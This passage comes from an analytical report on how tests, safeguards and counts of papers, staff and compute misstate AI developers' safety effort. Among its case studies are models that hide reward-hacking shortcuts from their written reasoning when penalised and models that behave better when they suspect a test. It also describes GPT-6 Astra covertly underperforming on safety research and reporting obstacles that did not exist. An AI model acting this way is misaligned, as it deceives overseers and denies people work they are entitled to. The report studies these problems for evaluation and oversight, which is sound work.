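Pooling therefore favours models that flag patients whom the treatment can't help. Those patients still have the bad outcome, so the predictions look correct. When a model flags treatable patients and treatment prevents the outcome, its alerts count as false alarms, although a hospital would usually prefer that model. Schuler and colleagues show that even accurate sensitivity figures may not reveal this difference. Two alarms may each identify 100 of the 200 patients who will deteriorate, but if one mostly finds patients who are beyond help, it will prevent far less harm. The number of correct alerts is an upper limit on the number of patients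 an alarm can save.

Chen and colleagues' method reweights the treated patients so that they resemble the people who would, or would not, have had the bad outcome without treatment. It estimates those groups from each patient's risk without treatment and the treatment's effect on that patient. They tried it on data from a trial at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, in which 58% of 1,518 discharged patients were assigned phone calls meant to prevent readmission. They tested whether a newer risk model predicted readmission better than the hospital's existing index. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, they needed more than 1,000 patients using the control group alone, but only about 200 using the new method.

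That is a large saving for an expensive trial. But the method depends on good estimates of risk and treatment effects, which are hard to make from 200 patients, and Chen and colleagues advise checking them first. Naive pooling needed nearly 500 patients in the same trial. In a separate test on urinary infections, naive pooling ranked models less accurately than using the control group alone.

### When a hospital retrains the alarm

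The same distortion can enter the warning model when hospitals update it to keep up with changes in patients and treatments, because the newest records already reflect the effects of the old model's alerts. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a risk score that identifies a drug as a cause of emergency admissions. Doctors take their patients off the drug and admissions fall. A new score that links patients' original prescriptions to these later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger.

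Repeatedly retraining a model can make its scores swing back and forth. Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk of deteriorating without treatment, treatment halves that risk, and staff treat anyone whose score is above 30%. The first model gives the group a score of 50%, so staff treat them and 25% deteriorate. The hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's results, so the next score is 25%. Staff stop the treatment, half the patients deteriorate, and the following model gives them 50% again. Each model's score matches the previous year's results, but the patients go untreated every second year.

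Liley and colleagues studied the more general case, in which staff respond gradually. If the response is weak enough, the scores settle at a level that already includes the effect of treatment. If raising the score by one point near that level lowers the next model's score by at least a point, the scores generally keep swinging between two values. Even when the scores settle, treatment doesn't generally go where it would prevent the most harm.

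They also prove that a better modelling method can appear to perform worse once staff act on its predictions, which could lead a hospital to reject a good update. They criticise a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration to allow updates as long as developers monitored performance, because treatment can distort the performance figures.

Liley and colleagues suggest modelling the treatment explicitly, not using the score for some patients, or keeping the score fixed and adjusting the treatment instead. The second option is the simplest, but the patients without a score lose whatever benefit it brings.

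### What a company would need

Alder has the same problem as the hospital when its staff suspend the accounts that its monitoring system flags. It would need to know the effect of a suspension to correct its record of false alarms. A hospital may have trials of its treatment, but Alder would have to find out how many suspended users would otherwise have carried out an attack, and how many opened another account or used a rival's chatbot. Alder could hardly leave a random selection of suspected criminals alone, but it might randomly assign the least serious cases to a suspension or a warning.

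It would also need a record of every alarm and of what staff did next. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that patients were tested within four hours of 74% of alarms from a hospital system called BEACON, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. Staff were probably ordering tests in response to the alarms, though some of those patients may have been getting visibly worse and would have been tested anyway. For Alder, a log that listed alarms but not suspensions would be of little use, because staff might have ignored the alarms.

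Finally, nothing else that affects attacks should change at the same time. If Alder released a more capable model in the month it introduced the monitor, attacks could rise even if the suspensions were working. Alder could run the monitor on the previous year's conversations to see which accounts it would have flagged and how many were later linked to attacks. This would give a fair estimate of the monitor's accuracy on the old model's users, but the new model might attract different criminals.

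## How a developer's own safeguards and training distort tests of its model

A developer's safeguards and training can change the results of tests on its model. Filters stop some answers before users see them, training teaches the model to refuse, and the model may recognise a test and behave differently. Some of these effects make the developer look safer than it is, and others less safe.

### The model and the product

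Most benchmarks send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly, but most of the public uses a chat product built around the model. The product gives the model hidden instructions, and it may add filters, web search, monitoring and account bans. If these additions reduce harm, an API test should make the product look less safe than it is, but recent comparisons show that API tests can also make a product look safer than it is.

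In August 2026, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They used GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out users. Of their 401 questions, 198 came from BBQ, the test of stereotypes, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering seven kinds of safety problem. They asked each question three times on the website and three times through the API, both with web search on and with it off, and collected 4,812 answers.

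| Test | Web search | Correct on the website | Correct through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| BBQ | On | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| SafetyBench | On | 84.4% | 80.6% |

The differences on BBQ are small enough to be chance. Those on SafetyBench are probably real, and they change direction when search is on. Some of the disagreement between answers is random, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers differed 4.3% of the time and two website answers 8.2%, while an API answer and a website answer differed 10.3% of the time.

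The study doesn't measure how much harm ChatGPT's safeguards prevent. A typical SafetyBench question asks whether a passage is discriminatory, which isn't a request that a filter should block. ChatGPT never refused a SafetyBench question in either setting, and it refused only six times on BBQ. Encarnación and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks may not reveal differences in moderation. They also argue that a refusal that appears on one run but not the next is useless as a safeguard. Such inconsistency would be alarming for a dangerous request, but these were harmless questions about stereotypes that ChatGPT arguably should have answered every time.

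Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a broader comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, and the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the chat products. For ChatGPT, switching from the API to the chat product lowered accuracy about as much as switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.3.

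The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the product by adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions and varying the settings that control randomness and reasoning, but neither reliably closed the gap. Part of the gap may arise because the product uses a different version of the model, since developers don't generally reveal exactly which version a product uses. Outsiders therefore have to test the product itself to learn how it behaves.

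Safeguards should matter more when a conversation becomes risky. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, on the website and through the API, with another AI playing a user who was drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. Each of the 14 scenarios ran for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded every reply.

For ChatGPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, as the website version. The website version also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller, and the website version showed more harmful behaviour. An API test would therefore have overstated how much harmful behaviour website users saw from ChatGPT-4o and understated it for ChatGPT-5.

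Testing only through the API would also have exaggerated OpenAI's progress between the two models. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. Through the API, the ratio must have been around six or more. These figures come from only 14 conversations per version, though, and Kirgis and colleagues found that the behaviour of the same API version reversed between two tests run two months apart.

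All three teams kept conversations separate, using logged-out sessions, temporary chats or accounts with memory turned off. This is sensible, because one question could otherwise affect the answer to another, but it also excludes safeguards that depend on a user's history. Alder suspends accounts after a pattern of suspicious requests, and a test that starts afresh for each question would never trigger a suspension. Even a test of the real product can therefore make it look less safe than it is.

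### Unofficial services

Developers block API sales in some countries for legal and security reasons, and many researchers there buy access from resellers instead. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 of them used in 187 research papers, and tested three services on eight models each.

Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed a check that identifies a model from its answers. Some services seemed to be supplying a cheaper model than the one they advertised. In a controlled trial, the check wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services, so one would expect fewer than one false alarm in 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, yet it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers couldn't establish why.

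Safety results from resellers were wrong in both directions. Under one kind of attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher who relied on a reseller would have thought Google's model safer than it was. The resellers' versions may have been too weak to give useful harmful answers, like the phone agents that did no harm because they couldn't do the task. For GPT-5-mini, one reseller's score was 0.04, double the official 0.02, though both scores are tiny.

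These errors are unrelated to the developer's safety effort, although its restrictions on sales helped create the market for resellers. A safety score for a named model is hard to interpret unless the researchers also name the service that supplied the answers.

### Holding a model back

A developer can also reduce harm by limiting who can use a model. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, Google planned to use the partners' feedback to improve the guardrails before offering the model to developers, businesses and consumers.

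Google gave up sales by delaying Argon's release, so the delay counts as safety effort to the extent that safety was the reason for it. No test of the model could measure that effort. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had placed Argon level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra while the public couldn't use Argon.

With restricted release, one name can also cover several systems. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reported that Google said it would give trusted defenders a version of Argon without cybersecurity guardrails. A test of that version would show what a vetted defender can do with Argon, but would overstate what the public could do with the guarded version.

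But not every delay reflects safety effort. Soon afterwards Google announced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a benchmark index before the public could use it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #192*, attributed this to bad marketing. A company may also delay a release because it is short of chips or still fixing ordinary faults.

An auditor could distinguish these cases by finding out when the product was otherwise ready. If Alder's engineers finished everything except the filter in March, and the company held the release for the filter until May, it gave up two months of sales for safety. If its data centre wasn't ready until May either, the filter didn't delay the release.

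### A penalty that made the record look better

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the program's tests so that the broken version passes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen this as a large improvement.

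However, the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of Google's safety report, which adds that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The model was probably taking more shortcuts and mentioning them less often.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that their number rose in line with those features, to 126. The shortcuts it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46:

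$$100 \times 0.112 \approx 11, \qquad 126 \times 0.364 \approx 46.$$

The number of shortcuts the model did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%. The 61% drop is much larger because it measures how often words about shortcuts appeared, and a model can mention a shortcut in fewer words. If the number of openly mentioned shortcuts had fallen by 61%, the total number of shortcuts would have fallen by about 45%, which would have been progress but would be hard to reconcile with the solutions.

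Google also had a comparison run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to Argon. But the mechanism is simple enough to occur elsewhere. If training penalises a shortcut only when the model writes about it, the model can avoid the penalty either by doing the task properly or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

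Judging a model by how rarely its written reasoning mentions shortcuts can make it look safer than it is, and can also penalise a careful developer. Google tries to keep written reasoning informative by not training directly against its monitors, according to safety report passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. A ranking based on these mentions would favour a rival that had trained its model not to mention shortcuts. Graders would do better to count shortcuts in the finished work and ask whether the developer had ever penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

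### Refusals that hide an ability

Developers run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by planning a cyberattack. If the model has learned to refuse such requests, it scores low even if it has all the necessary knowledge. The low score may fairly describe what an ordinary user can get, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do if the safeguards failed or a thief copied the model and removed them.

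Suppose Alder's model faces 100 dangerous tasks. It refuses 90, completes six and fails four. Its score is 6%, but it might have been able to complete every task it refused. If it completes a share $s$ of the tasks and refuses a share $r$, the share it is able to complete lies between

$$s \quad\text{and}\quad s+r,$$

which for Alder means anywhere from 6% to 96%. If the refused tasks were like the others, the best estimate would be $s/(1-r)$, or 60%. But developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, and those may be harder or easier than the rest.

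Filters have a similar effect on what a tester sees. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports results for Google's Gemma 3 27B with and without a filter that blocks requests it judges harmful. With the filter, the safety score rose from 91.5 to 96.8, while the rate of responsive answers fell from 79.2% to 61.8%. A more accurate filter raised the safety score only slightly further, to 97.4, and cut the responsive rate to 54.6%. The filters did not change the model itself, so a tester who saw only the filtered system would have underestimated how much the model could answer.

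Google avoids part of this problem by judging capability without the added safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels that way, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats protections against misuse separately. Google says in the report's executive summary that it cannot rule out that "the unmitigated model" is approaching two misuse thresholds. A model at the first could significantly help people planning major cyberattacks, and a model at the second could supply information useful for biological weapons.

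That warning is about Argon without its safeguards, so the product with safeguards could be much safer. If a rival tested only its finished product and reported a low score, its product would look less dangerous than Google's even if the underlying models were equally capable. Such a comparison penalises the developer that tested more thoroughly.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI checked how often six models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with a range of 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

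If suspicion improves behaviour, a gap this large can badly distort a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones, the rates of misbehaviour are

$$0.10 \times (1-0.8) = 2\% \quad\text{in the test},$$

$$0.10 \times (1-0.1) = 9\% \quad\text{in real use}.$$

The test would then understate the problem by a factor of 4.5. This is close to a worst case, because a model can write that it suspects a test and then behave as it would have anyway. It can also change its behaviour without writing down any suspicion, in which case a count of written remarks is too low. The test could also overstate the problem, if a model takes more risks because it concludes that nobody real can be hurt.

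Mowshowitz notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Google models, but finds mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. In one piece of reasoning he quotes, Argon decides not to sabotage a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." The decision was good, but the reason gives little assurance about how Argon would act if it didn't expect researchers to write about it.

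### Testing with and without each safeguard

A tester can separate what a model can do from what its safeguards prevent by running the same tasks with and without each safeguard. For example, if Alder's system has refusal training and a filter, testers could give each version the same 100 dangerous tasks.

| Version of Alder's system | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 60 |
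| Refusal training only | 12 |
| Filter only | 15 |
| Both safeguards | 6 |

Alder should publish both the 60 and the 6. The 60 describes the danger if someone steals the model or removes its protections, and the 6 describes what a customer can get from the product. Readers who saw only the 60 would miss all of Alder's safety work, while those who saw only the 6 couldn't distinguish Alder from a company whose model was too weak to complete more than six tasks.

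The safeguards stop 54 of the 60 tasks, or 90%. The percentage is a better basis for comparing companies than the count, because a weaker model completes fewer tasks for safeguards to stop. If a rival's model completes ten tasks without safeguards and one with them, its safeguards also stop 90%, but that is only nine tasks. Neither figure measures what the safeguards cost or how long they would hold against a determined expert.

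Crediting each safeguard separately is harder. The filter stops 45 of the 60 tasks when added to the unprotected model, but only six more when added after refusal training. Refusal training alone lets through 12 tasks (20%), and the filter alone lets through 15 (25%). If they worked independently, together they would let through 5%, or three tasks. They let through six because they tend to catch the same requests.

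Overlap between safeguards can mislead a tester who removes one at a time. Removing the filter raises the total from 6 to 12, and removing refusal training raises it to 15, so either might seem dispensable, but removing both raises it to 60. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations doubles with each added safeguard, so five safeguards require 32 versions. Testing only the full system, the unprotected model and the system with each safeguard removed requires seven, though it can still miss overlaps between particular pairs.

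The main obstacle for outside testers is lack of access. They can't switch off a company's filter, and Wang, Baumann and colleagues showed that testers can't reliably rebuild the product from the API either. They need the developer's help, which xAI reported giving its outside testers for Grok 4.

Even the developer cannot simply switch off a model's refusal training. It can test a copy saved before that training, but the copy may lack skills the model learned later. It can also train the finished model to stop refusing, but this can damage other abilities. Either way, the test may underestimate what the model could do without refusal training, and therefore how much that training prevents.

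Some safeguards, such as account suspensions, don't fit into a short test. Measuring the effect of suspensions would require accounts with a history and staff who respond as they normally do. Unlike a safeguard, a model's ability to recognise tests isn't something a developer can simply turn off. Comparing tests with records of real use helps, but the tasks also differ, which may explain a difference in behaviour. Given the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues saw within two months, it would also be unwise to compare a protected version tested in June with an unprotected one tested in August.

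US law prohibits deliberately generating sexual images of children, even to test a safeguard, according to the position paper *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026). Some developers therefore test with harmless stand-ins, and others avoid such tests altogether. A test with stand-ins can show that a filter blocks them, but developers have to assume that it would also block the real material.

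## Counting safety papers, staff and computing power

Outsiders can estimate how much a company puts into safety by counting its safety papers, its safety staff, or the computing power it gives to safety research. These counts reflect effort more directly than benchmark scores do, because testing a company's safeguards can't show what resources went into building them. But companies choose what to publish and which jobs to label as safety work, and they rarely disclose how they use their chips.

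### A count of company research

In January 2026, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counted the research that three companies listed on their websites: 59 posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023. Finke gave each title to a language model, which estimated the probabilities that the work concerned safety, capability or something else. He counted a title as safety research if its safety probability was at least one half, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its safety share changed over time.

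Anthropic's share clearly fell, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that OpenAI is much better than its reputation, and that Anthropic's standing as "the safety company" mostly dates from 2023.

The samples are small for such conclusions. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, and a share of 50% measured from six posts has a margin of error of roughly 40 percentage points. Fitting a curve helps because it uses data from neighbouring years, but Finke notes that the companies' 90% confidence intervals still overlap or nearly overlap. The classification is also crude. If the language model gave a title a 45% chance of being about safety, 30% capability and 25% something else, the title would count as non-safety even though safety was the most likely topic.

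Finke thinks the biggest fault is that every item counts equally. A year's work by 20 people counts as much as a short post by one person, and a paper in Google DeepMind's index isn't equivalent to a post on OpenAI's front page. Finke suggests counting preprints instead and perhaps weighting them by their number of authors. That would make the items more comparable, but it wouldn't reveal research that companies don't publish.

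Forum readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raised two more serious problems. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not included. Another argued that companies publish little of their research on frontier language models, while Google DeepMind freely publishes its work on scientific applications, which makes DeepMind's safety share look smaller. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months. The second reader answered that companies rarely share research that would improve frontier models, even after a delay.

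### What companies choose to publish

Suppose Alder completes 100 research projects a year, and 30 of them are about safety. It publishes 60% of the safety projects, because they improve its reputation and reveal little that rivals can use, but only 10% of the others. Outsiders see 18 safety papers and seven other papers, so safety appears to make up 72% of Alder's research. If Alder starts publishing 20% of its other work, outsiders see 18 safety papers and 14 others. The apparent safety share falls to 56%, although Alder has done the same research.

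Let $s$ be the true safety share, $p$ the proportion of safety work that a company publishes, and $q$ the proportion of its other work that it publishes. The safety share of publications is

$$v = \frac{sp}{sp+(1-s)q}.$$

The table adds two more cases. In one, Alder really does less safety research. In the other, the researcher overlooks a website that holds a third of Alder's published safety work, and so counts only 40% of the safety projects.

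| What happens | True safety share | Safety work counted | Other work counted | Apparent safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Alder publishes more of its other work | 30% | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Alder does less safety research | 17.6% | 60% | 10% | 56% |
| The researcher overlooks a website | 30% | 40% | 10% | 63% |

The same fall from 72% to 56% can therefore result from a publicity decision or a cut of about two-fifths in safety research. Finke recognised the first possibility for Anthropic, whose capability teams may simply have become more vocal. A downward trend could also appear if Anthropic gradually moved more of its safety posts to the overlooked site.

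OpenAI's rising share has the same problem in reverse, because a company can appear more committed to safety by publishing less of its capability research. If a company that used to publish 20% of its capability research cuts that to 10%, its apparent safety share in this example rises from 56% to 72%.

Rearranging the formula gives the true share from the published one:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{v}{1-v}\times\frac{q}{p}.$$

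To estimate safety's share of a company's research from its share of the company's papers, a researcher needs only the ratio of the publication rates for safety projects and other projects. When half of the papers are about safety, safety makes up 33% of the research if the company is twice as likely to publish a safety project as any other, and 9% if it is ten times as likely. To compare two companies, or the same company in two years, a researcher has to assume that the ratio is the same in both. An auditor with a list of internal projects could check this assumption, but could also use the list to count the safety projects directly.

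### Counting people

Staff counts include people whose work never appears in public. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the leading companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to a second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, leaving about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

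Mentat points out that the count doesn't define safety work. People who block fraudsters, write policy or study how to control future AI systems may all have "safety" in their job titles, and others do safety work without the title. Suppose Alder has 20 staff with "safety" in their titles, who spend a quarter of their time preparing product launches, and 100 product engineers who spend a fifth of their time on filters and monitoring. Counting titles gives 20 people, but the safety work adds up to 15 + 20 = 35 full-time jobs. If Alder then moved its safety team into product teams under new titles, the count would drop to zero even though everyone was doing the same work.

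The share of staff who work on safety also depends on hiring elsewhere in the company, since the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If Alder had 40 safety staff among 1,000 employees and then hired 1,000 salespeople, its safety share would halve without anyone leaving the safety team. The share of researchers who work on safety would be a better measure, though it would still miss the engineers in the product teams.

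Departures are easier to interpret when one person counts staff before and after using the same definition. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that, by a former researcher's estimate, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) had left. This was strong evidence that this kind of work had lost experienced people, as long as the former researcher knew about any replacements. The estimate can't be compared with Olson's 200, which may include people working on the everyday misuse of chatbots.

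*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole technical safety field has the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, including researchers at companies and nonprofits. Combined with Olson's figure, this would mean that four companies employ about 62% of the field, but the two counts are from different years and probably use different definitions. Outsiders sometimes estimate a company's safety staff from its research agenda and publications. These estimates have the same bias as the company's publications, so they can't serve as an independent check.

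Better data would have to come from the companies, through surveys like the AI Safety Index's or audits that compare payroll records with the work people do. But even an accurate headcount is becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Soni reported that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

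### Promises and estimates of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised amount.

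Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the 20% figure would soon have overstated its effort, because the promise covered a fixed amount of computing power while the company kept growing. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI disclosed using 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. If "secured" meant the capacity in use at the end of 2023, the team's 20% would have been 0.04 gigawatts. That would have been 7% of OpenAI's capacity a year later and 2% by the end of 2025.

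Epoch AI also converts such figures into chip counts. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, so the estimate seems fairly solid. The figure for Anthropic is less certain because it depends mainly on an estimate that OpenAI, a competitor, gave in a memo to investors.

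These estimates are useful for comparing the companies' sizes, but they don't separate safety research from other uses. Outsiders also can't find the safety share by subtracting everything else, because the totals are too uncertain. If OpenAI used 3% of its chips for safety research, that would be about 52,000 H100 equivalents, but the range for its total is 940,000 wide.

Dollar estimates of research spending come a little closer to measuring safety effort. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs that produced released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Most of OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments, artificial training data and other research, including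 safety research. That figure is therefore a rough upper limit on what OpenAI spent on computing for safety research, but it is far too high to be useful. It also leaves out safety training that was part of the final runs.

### What a company's own figure can show

Anthropic can use its own records to measure the share of its research computing that goes to safety. Its figure for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 was 6%. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), this includes alignment (making a model act as people intend), interpretability (studying how a model works inside) and safety tests. A single week may be unrepresentative, since the share will be unusually high if a company happens to be testing a new model for dangerous abilities.

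The safety share was 12% for research that AI carried out, so it must have been below 6% for the rest. Suppose AI-run research used a quarter of the computing power. The share for the rest would then have been

$$\frac{0.06 - 0.25\times 0.12}{0.75} = 4\%.$$

If AI took over more of the research and those two shares stayed the same, Anthropic's overall safety share would still rise.

The share of research computing used for safety also leaves out safeguards that run in finished products. Alder's filter checks every customer's request, and if this uses 5% of the computing power that serves customers, that computing is safety effort but isn't research. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log all their computing by purpose and publish the shares. Monitoring would have its own label, separate from research and from serving customers.

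Companies would be tempted to relabel their work in such logs. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to be reliable if companies do this, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic reported using 6% of its research computing for safety, which is a smaller share of its total computing. If Dean and Larsen mean six percentage points of all computing, the error could therefore be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share. With an error that large, the log could show whether a company had moved half its chips away from capability research, but not whether it had doubled its safety research from 3% to 6%.

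The answer also depends on what the definition is for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want rules that would help slow AI development. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, and they aren't concerned about how the rules classify work that needs little computing power. Both choices suit that purpose, but they would make the log a poor measure of safety effort. Work that advances both safety and capabilities would tend to count as capability research, and a safety study that took ten people a year but little computing power would add almost nothing to the total.

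Outside checks would make the companies' figures more credible. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, to monitor figures such as these. The evaluators could check how staff labelled a sample of the work and whether the July week was typical.

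### Safety spending in financial filings

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their finances in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A safety budget in a prospectus would therefore deserve more trust than one in a blog post. Denain and Wu have found that prospectuses are the best source so far on research computing, because Z.ai and MiniMax both disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

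Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in September 2026, did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). It is less clear whether Anthropic added a figure to the public version of 26 October. The costs newspapers reported from both versions are broad categories. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) gives $8.95 billion for the same category in the first half of 2026.

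Epoch AI thinks most of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 were for research and training. If half of the $7.33 billion was for research and 6% of that was for safety, Anthropic spent about $220 million on computing for safety research that year. This estimate excludes salaries. It also applies the 6% share from one week in July 2026 to all of 2025, so the real figure could easily be half or twice as much.

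The public filing did reveal another kind of effort. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns. In the draft, the company had told investors that new models drive use and revenue, so the delay probably reduced its sales. But accounts record money spent or received, so they have no separate entry for lost sales.

A company that wants credit from the public has a reason to make its safety effort look large, but a prospectus is written for investors, who may see that effort as a cost. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, a prospectus could understate the safety effort that a company's research blog might overstate.

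### When AI does worse work on safety research

Companies can spend money and computing power on safety research and get little research from it. OpenAI documented an example in a November 2026 study, "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks". One reader of Finke's count made a more extreme objection, that the companies' safety work could not prevent a catastrophe however much of it they did.

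When OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, they noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. To test this, they wrote pairs of programming tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), the code in each pair did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation made one version look like safety research and the other like capability research. The researchers scored the work against a checklist that the model couldn't see. Astra completed about 10% of the items on the safety versions and 16% on the capability versions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

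The tasks were otherwise the same, so the label must have caused the gap. The researchers then removed certain runs to find out where the gap came from.

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without written decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any written ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Astra's ethical doubts are therefore a plausible cause, even where it didn't write down a decision to do less. But the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Safety tasks seem to prompt more doubts, so removing every run with a doubt probably removes a larger share of the safety runs than of the others. The tasks that prompted doubts may also have been the ones Astra found hardest.

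OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hold back safety research. The company considers too much caution the simplest explanation, and telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks the model was uncomfortable with work such as training other models to get around safeguards. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that a well-behaved model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

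In everyday use at OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in only 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capability requests. Counting these decisions could miss most of the problem, because removing the runs that contained them in the experiment reduced the gap only from 5 points to 4.7.

This kind of underperformance can even make a company's safety effort look larger. Suppose Alder's agents need 100 hours of computing to finish a capability project, but 160 hours to finish an equally difficult safety project because they keep abandoning good solutions. If Alder finishes one of each, it will log 62% of its research computing as safety work, although the work was evenly divided. Alder did use the extra 60 hours, but they produced no additional safety research.

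An OpenAI project on evaluating sabotage by AI models made no progress for days while researchers used Astra, then moved quickly once they switched to another model. The days before and after the switch would count equally as safety effort in a record of staff time or computing power.

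## Expert hours needed to defeat safeguards

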